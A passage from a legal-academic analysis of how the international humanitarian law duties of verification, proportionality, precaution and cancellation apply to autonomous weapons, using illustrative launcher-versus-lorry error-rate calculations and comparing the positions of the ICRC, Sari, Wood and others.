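Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), attackers must do everything feasible to verify that "the objectives to be attacked" are military objectives and that no rule protects them. The user of an autonomous weapon has approved only a category of target, from which the weapon picks the individual objects it strikes. A legal review can give a commander error rates for software that identifies launchers, but the duty applies to the particular vehicle in front of the sensor, and the review cannot establish whether that vehicle is a launcher.

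Sari traces this focus on the individual object through the drafting of the rule. A 1958 draft referred to "the objective, or objectives, to be attacked", and a 1973 commentary required identification "in a given case". Courts have read the law the same way. In the *Strugar* case, about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the Yugoslavia tribunal did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the appeals judges refused to infer from the character of the zones that attacks there were lawful.

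A commander can justify destroying a lorry only if there were good grounds for treating that particular lorry as a launcher. It is not enough that launchers were operating in the area.

### Four elements, shared between people and machine

Sari divides verification into four elements. The attacker gathers information about the object and its surroundings, judges how reliable the information is, and decides whether the object is legally a military objective, a step Sari calls legal characterisation. In the last element, which Sari calls individuation, the attacker confirms that the weapon is about to strike the object that the information describes.

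Article 57 expressly mentions only the legal characterisation. The other elements follow from what it means to verify something, and armed forces already expect them. The first feasible precaution listed in the US law of war manual is to review whether the information is accurate and reliable. Denmark wants several types of intelligence, preferably independent of each other. An expert manual on air and missile warfare says attackers should take enemy disinformation into account.

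In a planned air strike, people carry out all four elements, though usually different people for each. Staff at headquarters may validate a file about a building weeks before the strike, and the file can be accurate even if the pilot is looking at the building next door. Positive identification just before firing checks that the building the pilot is about to strike is the one in the file.

Sari compares two configurations modelled on real weapons to show how an autonomous weapon changes this division of work. One is based on the Harpy, which searches for radar emissions. The other is based on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that, according to its manufacturer, learns the characteristics of a type of target before the strike and then recognises it with an optical sensor. The pilot normally assigns each bomb a particular target, but Sari imagines the weapon searching an area for several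 categories of target, such as mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery, whose positions are unknown at launch.

| Element | People, before activation | Harpy, in flight | SPICE-250 in the looser use, in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Study the area, enemy equipment and civilian traffic | Detects radar emissions | Searches the area and detects possible targets |
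| Judging reliability | Test the sensors and set how close a match must be | Compares each emission with a library of hostile signatures | Compares each object with features it has learned |
| Legal characterisation | Decide that the category is a military objective and approve the profile | None | None, unless the weapon changes the profile by learning |
| Individuation | Nothing, because nobody has found an object yet | Commits to one emitter and strikes | Ranks the matches, tracks one and confirms it before impact |

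The Harpy has the easier task because the hostile emission it detects is the feature that defines the target category. A match therefore applies the operator's legal decision almost directly. The Harpy also strikes as soon as it confirms the match, which leaves little time for the situation to change.

The other weapon has to rely on proxies. An optical sensor cannot detect that a vehicle belongs to an artillery unit, only that it resembles vehicles in the training images. The weapon also has to track the object it first identified until impact, because an accurate match from a minute earlier is no help if the target drives under a bridge and a different vehicle comes out. If the weapon adjusts its own profiles or thresholds as it learns, it starts to redo the legal characterisation that people should already have finished.

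People can finish that step in advance only for categories with a reliable physical description. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian on the underlying problem that a system learns from precise labels, while the law uses terms that may be deliberately vague. Engineers can label ten thousand photographs "launcher" or "not a launcher", but they have no comparable way to label "offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time".

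### Whether anyone can finish verifying before activation

Sari concludes that nobody can fully meet the duty to verify a target when activating the weapon, because there is no specific object to single out until the weapon finds one. The duty therefore continues after launch.

The ICRC holds that only people should make legal assessments, so it wants them to finish those assessments before launch. The user must therefore ensure in advance that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. The user must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. In the ICRC's view, activating the weapon against enemy vehicles is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. The ICRC also considers it indiscriminate to activate the weapon without knowing what else might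 trigger it.

Sari replies that this position would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, because it requires people to make every legal determination before activation, and one of those determinations is impossible at that point. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not, since it wants to prohibit some of these weapons and restrict the rest. Sari thinks the ICRC must therefore allow the machine to perform part of the verification.

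He is right that nobody can verify an object that nobody has found. But on his own account, the duty that continues after launch binds people, and they may be unable to perform it if the weapon is out of contact. Whether they did everything feasible then depends on what they knew and arranged beforehand. Sari accepts delegating verification to a machine only if it can verify well enough, and somebody has to establish that before launch.

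The ICRC's demand that all possible strikes be lawful makes good sense as a condition for launching, but if it is taken literally, no weapon that ever makes mistakes could meet it. Elsewhere in the same paper, the ICRC more modestly asks that a user be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack will not be indiscriminate.

In the launcher search, the commander is responsible for verification before the search begins under the ICRC's approach, and may not start the search if lorries are likely to trigger strikes. Under Sari's approach, the commander settles the category of target and checks that the software is good enough, and the software may then make the final identification. Other things being equal, a person must still take part if this is feasible and would make the identification more certain. The attacker can leave the person out if the military disadvantage of the delay would outweigh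 the added protection, for example because the launcher would be gone.

Jensen wants the law to require the best possible application of the rules, whether by a human or a machine, rather than give people this priority. Even under that standard, a commander would have to compare the two, and cannot do so without knowing how often the machine's matches are wrong.

### What a match is worth

A false-match rate of 1% sounds low, but lorries outnumber launchers by a hundred to one. The software would on average produce these matches in an hour:

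- launchers: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9
- lorries: 200 × 0.01 = 2.0

If the system strikes every match, the share of strikes that hit launchers is 1.9 / (1.9 + 2.0), or about 49%, though the share in a single search may be higher or lower. If the software's errors are independent, the chance that it mistakes at least one lorry for a launcher in a single search is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

The reason is easier to see with odds. Before the software examines a vehicle, the odds that it is a launcher are 2 to 200, or 1 to 100. A launcher is 95 times as likely as a lorry to produce a match, so a match multiplies the odds by 95. They become 95 to 100, which is again a probability of about 49%. The match is strong evidence, but the vehicle was very unlikely to be a launcher beforehand.

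The same software would look excellent in a test with equal numbers of each vehicle. Among 100 launchers and 100 lorries, it would match 95 launchers and one lorry, so 99% of its matches would be correct. If both launchers had left the area before the search, all of the software's matches would be wrong. A commander who knows the error rates but not how many of each vehicle are in the area therefore cannot tell how likely a match is to be correct.

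The false-match rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one lorry in 2,000, for 95% of strikes in the search to hit launchers. By the rule of three, testers would need about 6,000 error-free encounters with lorries to support a rate that low.

### Whether the lorries can count as incidental harm

The commander might argue that the law tolerates some civilian deaths, and that destroying two launchers justifies hitting two lorries. Nathan Wood makes a related argument in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. He imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians usually inside. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone that recognises combat dress and weapons would kill the soldiers, but also three to five civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols.

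Wood argues that using the drone does not violate the principle of distinction. The commander directs either weapon at the command centre, and either is likely to kill civilians, but the drone kills fewer. He therefore treats the mistaken shootings as incidental harm, which is lawful if it is proportionate.

It would be strange if the law preferred the bomb, but the argument relies on the commander having already identified the command centre as a military objective. In the launcher search, the commander has identified no equivalent objective. The commander sends the weapon into 100 square kilometres of countryside, and the Milošević judgment suggests that the military character of a zone does not extend to everything the weapon finds there. The weapon would also have selected each lorry as a target, rather than hitting it because it stood next to one. Proportionality cannot make up for that,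 so the commander must first have done everything feasible to prevent the weapon from selecting lorries.

### Adding a second sensor or a human check

One feasible step may be to add a second sensor. Wood notes that radar, acoustic and thermal sensors can add to what a camera detects and greatly limit false matches. Suppose, again with invented rates, that the launcher system also carries a thermal sensor. Of the objects that the first sensor has matched, it confirms 95% of the launchers and 5% of the lorries. Alternatively, a person could look at every match before the strike, rejecting 90% of the lorries but also 5% of the launchers.

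| Who or what confirms a match | Launchers struck | Lorries struck | Share of strikes that hit launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.9 | 2.0 | 49% |
| Second sensor, fooled by 5% of the matched lorries | 1.8 | 0.1 | 95% |
| Second sensor, fooled by half of the matched lorries | 1.8 | 1.0 | 64% |
| A person | 1.8 | 0.2 | 90% |
| Second sensor (5%) and then a person | 1.7 | 0.01 | 99% |

The second sensor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The lorries that fool a camera may be the ones carrying long pipes, which could fool a thermal sensor as well. If the thermal sensor confirmed every lorry that the camera had wrongly matched, the share of correct strikes would drop slightly, to 47%, because the thermal sensor would still reject a few launchers.

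A person who sees only the same grainy image may be fooled by the same lorries, and how well people check matches under pressure is a separate question. But the workload here is light, because the software produces only about four matches an hour. If the data link works and launchers stay put for a few minutes, the commander could hardly call a human check infeasible. On Sari's reading, the duty to verify would then require one. The system would no longer be operating as an autonomous weapon, because a person would be approving every strike.

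### A radar, a lorry and a soldier

A hostile military radar is close to the best case for autonomous targeting because it is military by nature and transmits a signal that few other objects share. The weapon's user still has to check some things, such as whether a civil airport nearby has similar equipment or whether the enemy has set up decoy transmitters. Intelligence staff can usually answer these questions before launch.

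For a requisitioned lorry, even perfect recognition would not be enough to verify the target. If 10 of the 200 lorries are carrying enemy troops and the weapon strikes every lorry, only 5% of its strikes would hit a military objective, even if its software never mistook anything else for a lorry. The sensor cannot detect who is inside, and the passengers may change at the next stop. The ICRC therefore thinks attackers are not permitted to classify such objects as military objectives in advance.

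Civilian vehicles can change roles in other ways. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* reports that both Russia and Ukraine have used them for supplies, assaults and medical evacuation. A van that is a lawful target in the morning could therefore be carrying the wounded in the afternoon. An observer who watches soldiers board a lorry and keeps it in view can verify that it is a military objective, but a weapon sent to hit that lorry is not selecting a target, because the observer has already chosen it.

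A soldier's status can change within seconds. The law protects fighters who clearly express an intention to surrender and those whose wounds or sickness leave them unable to defend themselves, provided they do not keep fighting or try to escape. It also protects anyone the attacker should recognise as being in this position, even if the attacker fails to do so.

The ICRC points out that there is no single agreed way to surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle may look much like one preparing to fire it. The ICRC doubts that any target profile could cover all the relevant signals and wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

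Wood thinks critics expect more of these weapons than the law requires. Soldiers who surrender must make their intention clear, so attackers do not have to infer it. Software can learn to recognise gestures such as laying down arms and raising both hands, and some South Korean sentry systems reportedly already do. A wounded soldier who continues to fight remains a lawful target. The law also judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them. The crew of a fast jet cannot hear screams or see who is badly hurt, as infantry clearing a trench can, but this does not make attacking from a jet unlawful.

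The comparison with the jet is fair, but commanders also choose which weapon to send. If they could feasibly have used one with better sensors or a person watching, the chosen weapon's poor view is a weak excuse. Recognisable gestures are also the easier part of the problem, because an unconscious soldier cannot signal anything and the law does not require a signal.

Both sides accept that an attacker may not fight on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC warns that swarms of weapons unable to recognise surrender or incapacity could break this rule. Wood infers that autonomous weapons probably need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who have surrendered or can no longer fight. If they lack it, an attacker should use them in ways that avoid the problem, such as single strikes that cannot be followed by another on the wounded.

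Limiting autonomous weapons to attacking objects does not fully solve this, because many objects have crews. If a launcher's crew climb down and stand beside it with their hands up, software that looks only for launchers will still correctly report a match.

### Doubt, and whether a number can express it

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as an ordinary lorry. Neither rule specifies how much doubt is enough, and the standards Sari collects differ widely.

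| Source | When an attack may go ahead |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary (1987) | Not while there is even slight doubt; the attacker must seek more information |
| United Kingdom | Unless there is "substantial doubt" |
| Norway | If it is more likely than not that the target is lawful |
| France and Spain | If there is reasonable certainty |
| United States | If the attacker honestly believes in good faith that the target is lawful, which excludes "mere speculation" |

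A match in the launcher search has a 49% chance of being a launcher, so it fails the first four tests. An American commander who knew the figure could hardly claim to believe that a particular match was a launcher. Norway's use of a fixed number can also give awkward results. If the area held 189 lorries instead of 200, slightly more than half of the matches would be launchers and each strike would pass Norway's test, although almost half of the strikes would still hit lorries.

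Sari thinks it is misconceived to look for a fixed threshold, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage and on the risk that a mistake would create. On this view, an attacker could act on weaker evidence against a launcher that is about to fire at a town than against one parked in a barn, though a guess would not be enough in either case.

He nevertheless believes that a machine can apply the rules on doubt. Software that holds fire whenever its confidence is below a set level treats the doubtful object as civilian, as the rules require. Whether a reasonable commander would accept that level is a question about the system's quality. Damian Copeland, whose book on legal reviews Sari cites, argues that words such as "doubt" refer to human thought, so a state may require people to make these decisions. The ICRC goes further and holds that the assessment of a person's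 status cannot be reduced to numerical values.

Even for launchers, a confidence score may mislead, because it usually describes how well an object fits the target profile, while the probability that the object is a launcher also depends on the proportion of launchers to lorries in the traffic. A match that was 99% likely to be correct in the evenly mixed test is only 49% likely to be in the search. Engineers could adjust the score for the number of lorries, but the adjusted score would be only as reliable as the latest count.

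Someone also has to choose the threshold. Suppose a stricter setting matched 80% of launchers and 0.1% of lorries. The system would then strike 1.6 launchers and 0.2 lorries per search on average, so 89% of its strikes would hit launchers. It would also miss 0.3 more launchers per search than before. Whether those extra misses are acceptable depends on what the launchers' rockets might hit, which the manufacturer cannot know when it sets the default.

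*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* proposes a test based on conduct for identifying human targets. In wars where fighters wear no uniforms, a cautious program would treat everyone as a civilian until conclusive evidence, such as aiming a weapon at friendly troops, showed that they were taking part in the fighting. It would miss lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by telephone, but Wood accepts this because the law resolves doubt in favour of civilian status. This default is sensible, but the software could still mistake a tool for a weapon with high confidence.

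A threshold can help implement the rules on doubt if the commander sets it for the particular search. It cannot replace them, because a person may have reasons for doubt that no sensor detects. If villagers report that refugees in lorries have started using a road, an officer should trust every match there less, even though the images and scores have not changed.

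## Setting the limits of an attack before activation

A commander who hears that refugees are using a road can trust each of the system's matches less, and can also limit the attack itself. Before activating the system, the commander decides what it may look for, where and for how long, how often it may strike and with which munition. The commander can sometimes also keep civilians out of its way. Nobody will choose the individual targets later, so these settings largely determine who could be hurt.

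### What the commander can set

| Setting | Precaution it mainly serves | Why tighten it | Why loosen it | Sign of a bad setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target types | Verification, choice between targets | Fewer civilian lookalikes | The enemy has several models of launcher | Matches with cranes or lorries carrying pipes |
| Area | Verification, proportionality | Fewer civilians, and staff can study it properly | Launchers may drive out of it | Strikes in places that nobody had studied, or rockets rising from the next valley |
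| Duration | Constant care, proportionality | Less time for the situation to change | Launchers may hide between salvoes | Strikes after the traffic count has gone stale |
| Number of strikes | Minimising civilian harm | Caps the damage if the software goes wrong | Several launchers may appear together | A run of strikes before anyone has checked the first |
| Munition | Choice of means | A smaller blast endangers fewer bystanders | A small warhead may leave the launcher working | Damage to houses some way off, or repeated strikes on one launcher |
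| Exclusion of civilians | Minimising civilian harm | Fewer people to hit by mistake | Closing a road also stops food and ambulances | Civilian traffic in a zone that the plan treats as empty |
| Warning | Effective advance warning | Gives civilians time to leave | Gives launcher crews time to leave too | People never heard it, or had nowhere to go |

When settings are too loose, the weapon can strike the wrong target, such as a lorry, and the mistake tends to be visible. When they are too tight, the weapon finds no target, and rockets it might have stopped hit people. An army that investigates only wrongful strikes will therefore miss the mistakes caused by tight settings.

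The first setting covers the type of target and also how narrowly the target profile is defined, which Boulanin and colleagues treat as a separate control. A profile that requires raised tubes as well as a long chassis would exclude many lorries, but it would also miss launchers moving with their tubes lowered. The ICRC adds a legal test, under which the user may choose only targets whose status will probably stay the same between activation and the strike.

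The duty to choose the objective that endangers civilians least is hard to apply to an autonomous weapon, because the weapon strikes whichever launcher it finds first. The commander has to make that choice through the settings. If half the launchers operate in open country and half among villages, and destroying either group would help about equally, the commander should limit the search to open country. Bombing the depot that supplies the rockets might be better still, and would not require an autonomous weapon.

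Features such as a sensor-based fuse or a self-deactivation mechanism also matter when an attacker chooses between autonomous weapons, and the law may require the attacker to use the one that its user can quickly deactivate. In the ICRC's view, however, such a feature does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions.

At sea and in the air, an attacker can declare and enforce an exclusion zone. The commander in the example cannot close roads behind enemy lines, but can still use a no-strike list. Boulanin and colleagues suggest using such lists to mark schools, hospitals and other places where civilians are likely to be.

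An exclusion zone creates a risk that the attacker will treat everything inside it as hostile. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac report that some states regard anyone or anything in a defined area of heavy fighting, sometimes called a "kill box", as presumptively a lawful target. Other states and campaign groups dispute this, and they have the better argument, because a farmer who ignores a warning or never hears it is still a civilian. The zone can make mistakes rarer, but the attacker still has to distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones inside it.

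Warnings raise a similar conflict between protecting civilians and finding launchers. Announcing that one valley will be searched at noon would probably empty it of launchers. A broader warning that tells drivers to keep off minor roads across the district at night reveals less and could still reduce traffic. The usual reason for omitting a warning is the loss of surprise, which is a strong reason to omit a specific warning but a rather weak one for omitting a general warning.

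### Proportionality before anyone knows the target

In the launcher search, the proportionality assessment weighs expected civilian harm against anticipated military advantage, and both depend on facts that do not exist yet. The harm depends on who is near the launcher when the munition arrives, and the advantage on which launcher it is and what its crew would otherwise have done with it. Destroying a launcher that threatens a town at the start of the hour may bring much less advantage by the end if the front has moved.

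The harm includes indirect effects. The ICRC counts any reasonably foreseeable effect caused by the attack, however distant in time or place. If a launcher stands beside an electricity substation, the commander may have to consider the effect on the hospital that the substation supplies.

The ICRC's demand that every possible strike be lawful also covers proportionality, so the commander must ensure in advance that no strike would be disproportionate. The ICRC admits that a commander can do this only if strict limits keep the number of potential outcomes small.

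Staff could divide the map into kinds of place, such as open fields, farmyards, the edge of a village and the bridge. They would then assume the system finds a launcher in each one at the worst plausible moment of the hour. If the harm would be excessive, or if they can't tell whether it would be, they would remove that place from the search or choose a smaller munition. An average over the whole area could hide an unlawful strike. For example, four strikes in empty fields and one beside a full school might average only a few casualties per launcher, even if the strike beside the school was unlawful.

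A bus can always break down next to a launcher, so much depends on which changes count as reasonably foreseeable. The ICRC does not specify how unlikely an event must be before a commander may disregard it, and disputes about particular attacks will probably be about that threshold.

Cherry and Johnson, two American military lawyers, view these weapons much more favourably than the ICRC does, but reach a similar practical result. In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, they expect commanders and operators to keep making the proportionality decision, because even experienced commanders find it difficult and machines are unlikely to manage it soon in a city. Like the ICRC, they would not let the system decide during its search that destroying a launcher justifies the loss of a farmhouse. Commanders would comply by sending the weapons to simple environments,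 or to places where other precautions can deal with the danger to civilians.

### One activation, one attack or several

Whether a commander may weigh the search as a whole depends on what counts as an "attack". Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary but does not specify when an attack begins or ends. This was already unclear for mines and other weapons that act after a delay.

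Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac describe two ways to determine when an attack begins. One is to ask when a person or object is directly endangered. That could be when the system starts comparing what it senses with the target profile, when it identifies a possible target, or only when it selects one. The other is to look for the act that sets the violence in motion. The 1996 amended protocol on mines suggests this second approach, since it regulates the moment a mine is placed. Activation is the nearest equivalent for an autonomous weapon, although a system might be activated at base and begin searching only when it reaches the target area.

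The ICRC considers every attack to begin when the weapon is activated, but it counts each selection and engagement of a particular person or object as a separate attack, even though they all began at the same moment. The United States took a looser view in a 2019 working paper, quoted by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, arguing that a single firing might be only one part of an attack and that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack at all.

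Suppose one launcher is firing at a town from an empty field, while another, nearly out of rockets, stands beside an inhabited farmhouse. If the whole search is one attack, the large advantage of destroying the first launcher could outweigh the harm at the farmhouse. If each strike is a separate attack, the strike on the second launcher has to be justified on its own, and it may well not be.

Several states, including Britain, France and Germany, have long maintained that military advantage means the advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC partly accepts this. A user assessing strikes on several radars can count the advantage of disabling the air-defence system they belong to, because the strikes serve one plan against one composite target. The attack as a whole must still be a finite event with defined limits. If strikes do not share a plan and target in this way, the user must assess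 each one separately.

This middle position is sensible because it puts the burden of justification on the commander who wants to combine the two launchers. Before activation, the commander should be able to explain how destroying both contributes to one result, for instance because they belong to a battery that cannot operate without them. Finding both within the same hour does not connect them. Additional Protocol I also forbids treating clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as one, a rule written against area bombing. A commander should not be able to avoid this rule by drawing a search boundary around the town.

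### How long an assessment stays valid

The passage of time creates the same uncertainty. If a commander studies the area at six in the morning and activates the system at nine, the information is already three hours old, and the last strike might come at ten, when it is four hours old. If the system needs forty minutes to fly to the area, the information is older still by the time it arrives.

No rule sets a maximum age for an assessment. According to Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, the prevailing view among states is that the limit depends on the surroundings. The more changeable a place is, and the more likely civilians are to be there, the closer in time the assessment must be to the use of force. An assessment of an empty stretch of sea could stay valid for hours, while one of a road junction near a market may be out of date in minutes.

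Some states and experts argue that the duty of constant care requires people to keep assessing the attack for as long as the weapon operates. Others reply that attackers need only take precautions that are feasible at the time, but this leaves open whether "the time" is when the weapon is activated or when it arrives over the target area. The ICRC wants attackers to collect and analyse information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack.

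A commander can set limits on an attack before this argument is settled. The assessment rests on a few facts, such as the number of lorries, the absence of refugees and the position of the front, and staff can write these down with a limit for each. They might decide that the lorry count is valid for one hour, and that the search must be cancelled if traffic doubles or anyone reports an evacuation. A fixed expiry time is easier to enforce than conditions like these last two, but it does not protect a column of refugees that arrives after ten minutes, so somebody also has to keep watching the road.

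### Cutting the area and the time

The effect of two of the settings can be calculated for the launcher search. With 200 lorries in 100 square kilometres during one hour, lorries appear at a rate of 2 per square kilometre per hour. The expected number of lorries that the software mistakes for launchers is then

λ = 2 × area × hours × 0.01

where 0.01 is the share of lorries that match the target profile. If the lorries appear independently of one another, the chance of at least one mistaken match is 1 − e^(−λ). For the full search, this gives 86%. The slightly higher figure of 87% in the discussion of verification assumed exactly 200 lorries, whereas this formula lets the number vary from one search to the next.

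Now suppose radar has traced recent rocket fire to one valley. The commander cuts the search to 20 square kilometres and 30 minutes. The table is based on the assumption that both launchers are inside the smaller area and that the system has time to find them.

| Area | Time | Lorries encountered | Expected lorry matches | Chance of at least one | Share of matches that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
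| 100 km² | 60 minutes | 200 | 2.0 | 86% | 49% |
| 100 km² | 30 minutes | 100 | 1.0 | 63% | 66% |
| 20 km² | 60 minutes | 40 | 0.4 | 33% | 83% |
| 20 km² | 30 minutes | 20 | 0.2 | 18% | 90% |

The same software makes a tenth as many mistakes, but most of the improvement in the last column comes from having reason to think the launchers are in the valley. An area of 20 square kilometres picked at random would contain 0.4 launchers on average. In an hour's search of it, the system would match about 0.4 launchers and 0.4 lorries, and 49% of its matches would be right, as before. Searching a smaller area always reduces the harm per search, but it makes each strike more reliable only if there is some reason to think that the launchers are there.

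Cutting the time the system is active helps only if most of the lorries are passing through. If they are parked, the system may detect nearly all of them in its first sweep, so stopping it after half an hour would change little.

The shape of the area can matter as much as its size. Suppose 160 of the 200 lorries keep to one main road, which lies within a strip of 5 square kilometres. Removing that strip from the full search would cut the expected lorry matches from 2.0 to 0.4 while still covering 95% of the area. However, the enemy might notice and move the launchers to the road.

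A limit on the number of strikes does little to improve accuracy, but it prevents the system from using every munition on a whole convoy it has mistaken for launchers. If the system may strike only twice in the full search, and its matches come in random order, it will hit about 1.1 launchers and 0.9 lorries on average, instead of 1.9 and 2.0 without the limit.

These limits help little if the commander repeats the search. Ten of the small searches cover as much area and time as the large one and produce the same total of 2.0 expected lorry matches. A brigade therefore needs a limit on all searches combined as well as on each one.

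### What the numbers leave out

The expected number of lorry matches, 0.2, counts vehicles, so it is the same whether a lorry carries only a driver or has thirty people in the back. It also omits bystanders, including those near a launcher that the software has identified correctly, who may suffer most of the harm in a farming district.

The formula also assumes that lorries travel singly. Suppose instead that the lookalikes travel in convoys of ten, and that the software mistakes all ten or none. With the same average of 0.2, the chance of any mistake in a search falls from 18% to 2%, but when a mistake does happen, the system would match ten lorries.

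Even a perfect forecast would not establish whether the harm is excessive, because there is no set number of civilian deaths that destroying a launcher justifies. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) writes about decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons, and warns against military software that makes it look as if there were such a number. She argues that proportionality is a judgement about a particular situation, and that nobody can fix it in advance with absolute arithmetic values.

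Her main example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without higher approval. The United States and some of its allies have used such values. Dorsey also cites a report in +972 Magazine, in which an Israeli operator described a standing permission to accept 20 civilian deaths when bombing anyone who had recently worn a Hamas uniform. She fears that commanders will treat such a threshold as an allowance. They may also anchor on the first casualty estimate they see and adjust too little when they learn more.

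The criticism is stronger for autonomous weapons. An officer who applies a cut-off value while watching a screen can still notice that a particular strike is senseless. If engineers programmed the system to strike launchers whenever it estimated fewer than three bystanders, nobody would ask whether destroying a particular launcher was worth two lives.

Commanders should still use numbers. Without the calculation, a commander might well believe that software with a 1% error rate was safe over 100 square kilometres. The estimate also helps commanders compare settings and reject bad ones. A cut-off can be useful too, if exceeding it sends the decision to a more senior officer and staying below it does not count as permission. Staff could guard against the slide that Dorsey describes by requiring the commander to write down, in words, what destroying the launchers would achieve and why the expected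 harm is acceptable.

### Fixed limits in a treaty

At present, commanders choose these settings under general rules, with a lot of discretion. The ICRC wants a treaty to take some of the choices away. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and all those that target people. For the rest, it proposes these restrictions:

- only targets that are military objectives by nature
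- limits on how long the weapon operates and over what area
- limits on the scale of use, including the number of engagements
- use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present
- human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate, as far as feasible

The proposal gives no figures for area, time or engagements. The restriction on the presence of civilians would have the greatest effect. Under it, the smaller launcher search would be as unlawful as the full one, however well the commander had chosen the valley, because it would still encounter about 20 civilian lorries.

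Cherry and Johnson made the main argument against this proposal in 2020, before the ICRC put it forward. In their view, existing law already adjusts to the circumstances. A weapon that could not tell military from civilian objects at all might be lawful on the high seas or in an uninhabited desert, but unlawful where the two are mixed. They expect commanders to restrict time, area and targets as each mission requires, so a fixed limit would either duplicate existing law or forbid lawful attacks. For example, a weapon that homes in on military radar signals may pose almost no danger to a village five kilometres from the nearest transmitter, but a fixed limit would still rule out the whole area because of the village.

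The objection is correct about the radar, but weaker than it sounds. Weapons treaties often forbid some uses that the general rules would allow, and the ICRC defends this as a balance between military usefulness and the risk to people. Treaties can also set precise limits. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single object. Counting submunitions is much easier than checking whether a commander's search area was reasonable, especially when the attacker holds the only records.

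That example also shows that fixed limits work best on the design of a weapon. No single limit on area or time would suit both an ocean and a suburb, so a treaty could instead require the user to set a boundary, a duration and a maximum number of strikes before every activation, and to record the reasons. The radar attack would remain lawful, and investigators could compare what the weapon did with the recorded limits. The rule on civilian presence is harder to defend in its present form, because it would prohibit nearly all use on inhabited land. A ban on searching where civilian objects could plausibly match the target profile would address the danger more directly, if combined with the ordinary rule on proportionality for bystanders. It would still prohibit the launcher search as long as lorries in the area could plausibly match the profile.

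## Cancelling or suspending an attack after launch

The limits a commander sets before activation cannot rule out every surprise. Refugees may reach the area ten minutes into the search, or a lorry may pull up beside a launcher that a munition is already diving towards. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty applies only when somebody can stop the attack or also requires attackers to preserve their ability to stop it.

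### What triggers the duty, and who holds it

Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if they discover that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, as a hospital or an ambulance does, or that the attack can now be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. Excessive harm can become likely even when the software has made no mistake, for example if a school bus breaks down next to a real launcher.

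The duty to cancel or suspend an attack arises when the problem "becomes apparent", a phrase the Protocol does not define. It suggests more than a faint suspicion, but attackers cannot wait for certainty. According to Sari, the duty to verify a target continues until the weapon has identified it, so a serious new doubt during the search is already a reason not to strike.

The paragraph on cancellation, unlike the one on verification, does not specify who holds the duty or to whom the problem must become apparent. The most natural reading is that the duty binds anyone in the attacking force who has the information and can act on it. Jensen quotes a similar reading of the verification duty from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of how international law applies to cyber operations. Under that reading, the duty falls on planners and decision-makers, but other people must still take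 appropriate steps if they learn that a target is protected.

One person may have the information and another the power to act. Suppose an analyst at headquarters, who cannot stop the strike, spots the refugees at 9:10. The system strikes at 9:20, and the officer who could have stopped it hears about them at 9:25. The army as a whole had both the information and the means to stop the strike, so an investigator should ask why the message took fifteen minutes. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) makes a similar point about verification, where responsibility can fall on everyone involved, from the intelligence services to the commander.

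Cancelling ends an attack, while suspending pauses it until the reason for stopping has gone. If the school bus drives off after five minutes, the commander may resume the attack, but only after checking the facts again. *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare* (Sassòli and Quintin, 2014) gives an example of delay. A group of experts accepted that, in rare cases, an air force that controls the sky ought to delay shooting down an aircraft over a densely populated area, unless it is an armed military aircraft.

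An autonomous weapon can suspend an attack only if it can go back to circling or hold its remaining munitions. A munition that cannot pull out of its dive and try again can only cancel the attack, usually by destroying itself or steering into empty ground. The commander also has to decide whether to call off a single strike, for example because a bus is beside one launcher, or the entire search, for example because refugees are spreading across the whole area.

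### A duty to stop, or also a duty to watch

On the narrower reading, the duty binds only people who learn that an attack is unlawful and can still cancel or suspend it. A gunner does not violate the duty when a child walks into the impact area two seconds after the gun fires. Jensen points out that attackers cannot stop some attacks after launch, such as a shell fired from a field cannon, and describes the duty to cancel as lasting until launch. He quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's observation that people have used weapons without perfect, up-to-date knowledge of the target area since at least the catapult.

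The comparison with a shell becomes weaker the longer a weapon stays in the air. A shell typically lands within a minute or two, but the launcher system searches for an hour. *Out of the Loop* (2013), an article that defends the legality of autonomous weapons, cites an American cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles, which can take a long time to arrive. A gunner also cannot call back an ordinary shell, while an army that sends out an aircraft without a radio link has usually chosen to leave the link out.

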